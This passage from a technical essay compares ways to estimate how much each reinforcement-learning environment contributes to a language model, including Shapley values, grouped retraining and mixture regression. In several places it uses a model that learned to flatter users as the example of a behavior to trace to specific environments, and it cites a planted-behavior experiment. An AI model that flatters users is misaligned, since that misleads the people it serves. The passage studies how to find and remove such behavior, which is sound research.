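The values are useful only if environments have similar effects on small and large models. The evidence for this comes mainly from pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a small model may also fail every attempt at a hard environment and so learn nothing from it. The environment would then look worthless, even if it taught the large model a great deal.

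Khatri and colleagues show that rankings can also change with the length of training. They describe the expected reward R after C GPU-hours with the curve

$$R=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where R₀ is the starting reward, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the point at which half of the possible gain has been reached, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 0 and B is 1 for two sets of environments. One has a ceiling of 50 and reaches half of it after 1,000 hours, while the other has a ceiling of 60 and needs 5,000 hours. After 1,000 hours the first set leads by 25 to 10. After 100,000 hours the second leads by 57 to 49.5.

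Khatri and colleagues found such reversals between training methods, not between sets of environments. For instance, allowing longer answers slowed learning at first but led to a better final model. They also left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because early results made the curves less stable, so a run of 1,000 GPU-hours on their 8-billion-parameter model would end before the fit began.

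A more cautious shortcut is to stop each run halfway and extrapolate. In their 100,000-hour run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest. This would halve the cost, but an error margin of 2 points is far too large for measuring effects of 0.1 points.

A branch keeps the full-size model, but it measures what further training on an environment adds rather than that environment's contribution to the whole run. If the model has trained on environments A and B before the branch begins, it already flatters users, and leaving A out of the last 5 percent of training won't undo that.

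The effects also shrink. If scores rise steadily, each environment adds only 0.005 points during a branch that lasts 5 percent of the run. The noise probably shrinks by less. If it builds up like a random walk, its standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.11, and permutation sampling needs 20 times as many branches as full runs for the same relative precision. Since each branch uses a twentieth of the compute of a full run, the developer saves no compute. A branch early in training would do better because scores usually rise fastest then. The branch column in the table above is therefore a best case that assumes the effects stay as large relative to the noise as in a full run.

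### Twenty groups instead of 300 environments

Grouping the environments reduces the compute needed without making the model smaller or the run shorter. With 20 groups of 15, each group adds 1.5 points, and the noise is still 0.5 points. A balanced design with 24 runs estimates every group's value with a standard error of 0.20 points. Also training on the complement of each run's subset brings the total to 48 runs and lowers the standard error to 0.14 points. The estimates are then Shapley values unless three or more groups interact.

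Forty-eight full runs take 4.8 million GPU-hours, while 48 small runs take 48,000, less than half of one full run. Full-scale runs would take a lot of compute for a smaller developer. Valuing the seven environments of INTELLECT-3 with the same method would take 16 full runs, or about 1.9 million GPU-hours. That is more than twice what Senghaas and colleagues used for all their post-training, including preliminary experiments, which took two months on 512 GPUs, or at most about 750,000 GPU-hours.

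Developers sometimes already have a few of the runs. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in six domains from one base checkpoint before combining what they had learned. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five separate runs in areas such as software and charts, each training its own small set of added weights. The results of runs like these could serve as the utilities of single groups if the training settings matched, but the Nemotron software run used twice the peak learning rate of the others.

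Single-group runs are a poor guide to what a group adds to a mixture, though. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that training on one environment severely damaged performance on other benchmarks, while training on all 21 together gave stable gains. *Olmo 3* (2025) similarly found that performance outside the training domain fell after single-domain training but improved steadily with a mixture. A group could therefore have a negative effect alone and a positive one in the full set. The Shapley value averages over both cases, but a developer who only trains on large mixtures may care more about the group's effect in the full set.

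The main drawback of grouping is that a group's total can hide differences among its members. A group worth 1.5 points might contain one environment that subtracts 1 point and 14 that add about 0.18 each. Grouping environments that are likely to have similar effects helps. He et al. found that adding new repositories, applications or websites improved performance more than adding new variants of existing ones. This suggests that environments built on the same repository or website overlap and belong in the same group.

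### Screening before retraining

To trace a behavior such as flattery to individual environments, the developer can use inexpensive scores to decide which ones deserve their own retraining. A possible procedure has three stages:

| Stage | What the developer does | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Records in-run scores for all 300 environments during the original run | 100,000, mostly for training the model anyway |
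| Grouped retraining | Makes 48 small runs with 20 players: the 10 most suspicious environments separately and the other 290 in 10 groups of 29 | 48,000 |
| Full-scale removal | Trains with both of the two strongest suspects, with only one, with only the other and with neither, four times each | 1.6 million |

The total is about 1.75 million GPU-hours, a fortieth of the compute needed for regression with full runs. Keeping the other 290 environments in the second stage protects against mistakes in the first. If screening missed an important environment, its group should still stand out, and the developer can split that group and test the parts.

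In the last stage, the standard error is about 0.35 points for the effect of removing each suspect and 0.5 points for the interaction between the two suspects. That is precise enough to confirm that an environment causes several points of flattery, but not to measure a contribution of 0.1 points. The last stage also gives leave-one-out effects, not Shapley values, so the developer would still need the second stage to divide the credit among all the players.

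Researchers have tested parts of this procedure. Gradient scores helped with filtering in the studies of rollouts, but they did little better than the size of the gradient in the planted-behavior experiment, so screening is the weakest stage. Screening could also miss a pair like A and B if the model trains on them in sequence, because in-run values would give all the credit to the later one.

The closest experiments to the second stage compare collections of environments. Zeng and colleagues trained models on subsets of a 256-environment collection and tested them on 50 other environments. Larger subsets consistently gave better results. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* used only four GPUs and 7,680 training samples per run, and tested on 30 held-out environments. These experiments show that such runs are practical at small scale, but they don't estimate each environment's value or check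 those estimates on a much larger model.

The third stage has the strongest precedents. In Nautiyal's earlier experiment, retraining without the rollouts that earned a bonus reduced the planted behavior in all three seeds. *LatentGym* (2026) reports four leave-one-out reinforcement-learning runs on an 8-billion-parameter model, which took about 270 GPU-hours in total. None of these studies combines all three stages.

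### Predicting subsets from data mixtures

A developer can also train models on a few dozen or a few hundred different mixtures and fit a function that predicts the score from each source's share of the data. Qian Liu and colleagues introduced RegMix for pretraining in 2024. They trained 512 models with 1 million parameters each on random mixtures, fitted a regression to the results, and used the mixture with the best predicted result to train a much larger model.

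With such a function, the developer can estimate the utility of a subset by setting the shares of the missing sources to zero and scaling up the rest. Calculating Shapley values from these estimates requires no further training. The number of runs needed to fit the function depends on how many coefficients it has. A linear function of 300 shares has about 300, so it needs about as many runs as the regression on subsets. Including a term for every pair of sources would add 44,850 coefficients, compared with 190 for 20 groups.

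The values can also be surprising, because the environments' shares of training must add up to 1. Suppose that training only on mathematics raises a score by 30 points, training only on logic raises it by 0, and an even mixture raises it by 15. Mathematics adds 30 when it comes first and 15 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 22.5. Logic adds 0 when it comes first and −15 when it comes second, so its value is −7.5. Logic's value is negative because it takes up half the training that would otherwise go to mathematics. These values are right if the amount of training is fixed, but not if the developer would train for longer to include logic.

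Predictions for subsets are riskier than predictions for ordinary mixtures. If every mixture in the experiment contains at least a little of each source, the function has to extrapolate when a share is exactly zero. It could easily miss that a small amount of B is enough to activate A. Including some runs that leave sources out entirely would reduce this risk and make the method similar to the regression on subsets.

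A single set of shares also can't describe a mixture that changes during training. *Data Mixing Agent* (2025) trains a separate model to adjust the shares during continued pretraining. In one example, that model began with more general data, rapidly increased the share of mathematics, and then increased the share of general data again until the shares settled near those RegMix recommended.

For reinforcement learning, He and colleagues come closest to a fitted mixture model. Their full formula predicts performance from the numbers of environments, tasks and rollouts per task. Including an interaction between environments and tasks raises the share of variation it explains from 93 to 98 percent, because extra tasks hardly help when there are few environments. But the formula only counts environments, so by symmetry it gives them all the same Shapley value. It can help a developer decide whether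 to buy 50 more environments, but not which of the existing 300 to keep.

Model merging could provide the missing detail. *To Mix or To Merge* also compares joint training with merging, which combines separately trained models into one. A developer could train 20 specialists, one for each group, in 20 runs, then merge and test any subset without further training. This assumes that a merged model behaves like one trained on the same groups together. If group A's tasks are impossible without a skill learned from group B, the specialist trained on A never learns to do them, and merging it with B's specialist can't add that ability. The developer would have to compare at least a few merged models with jointly trained ones before relying on the values.
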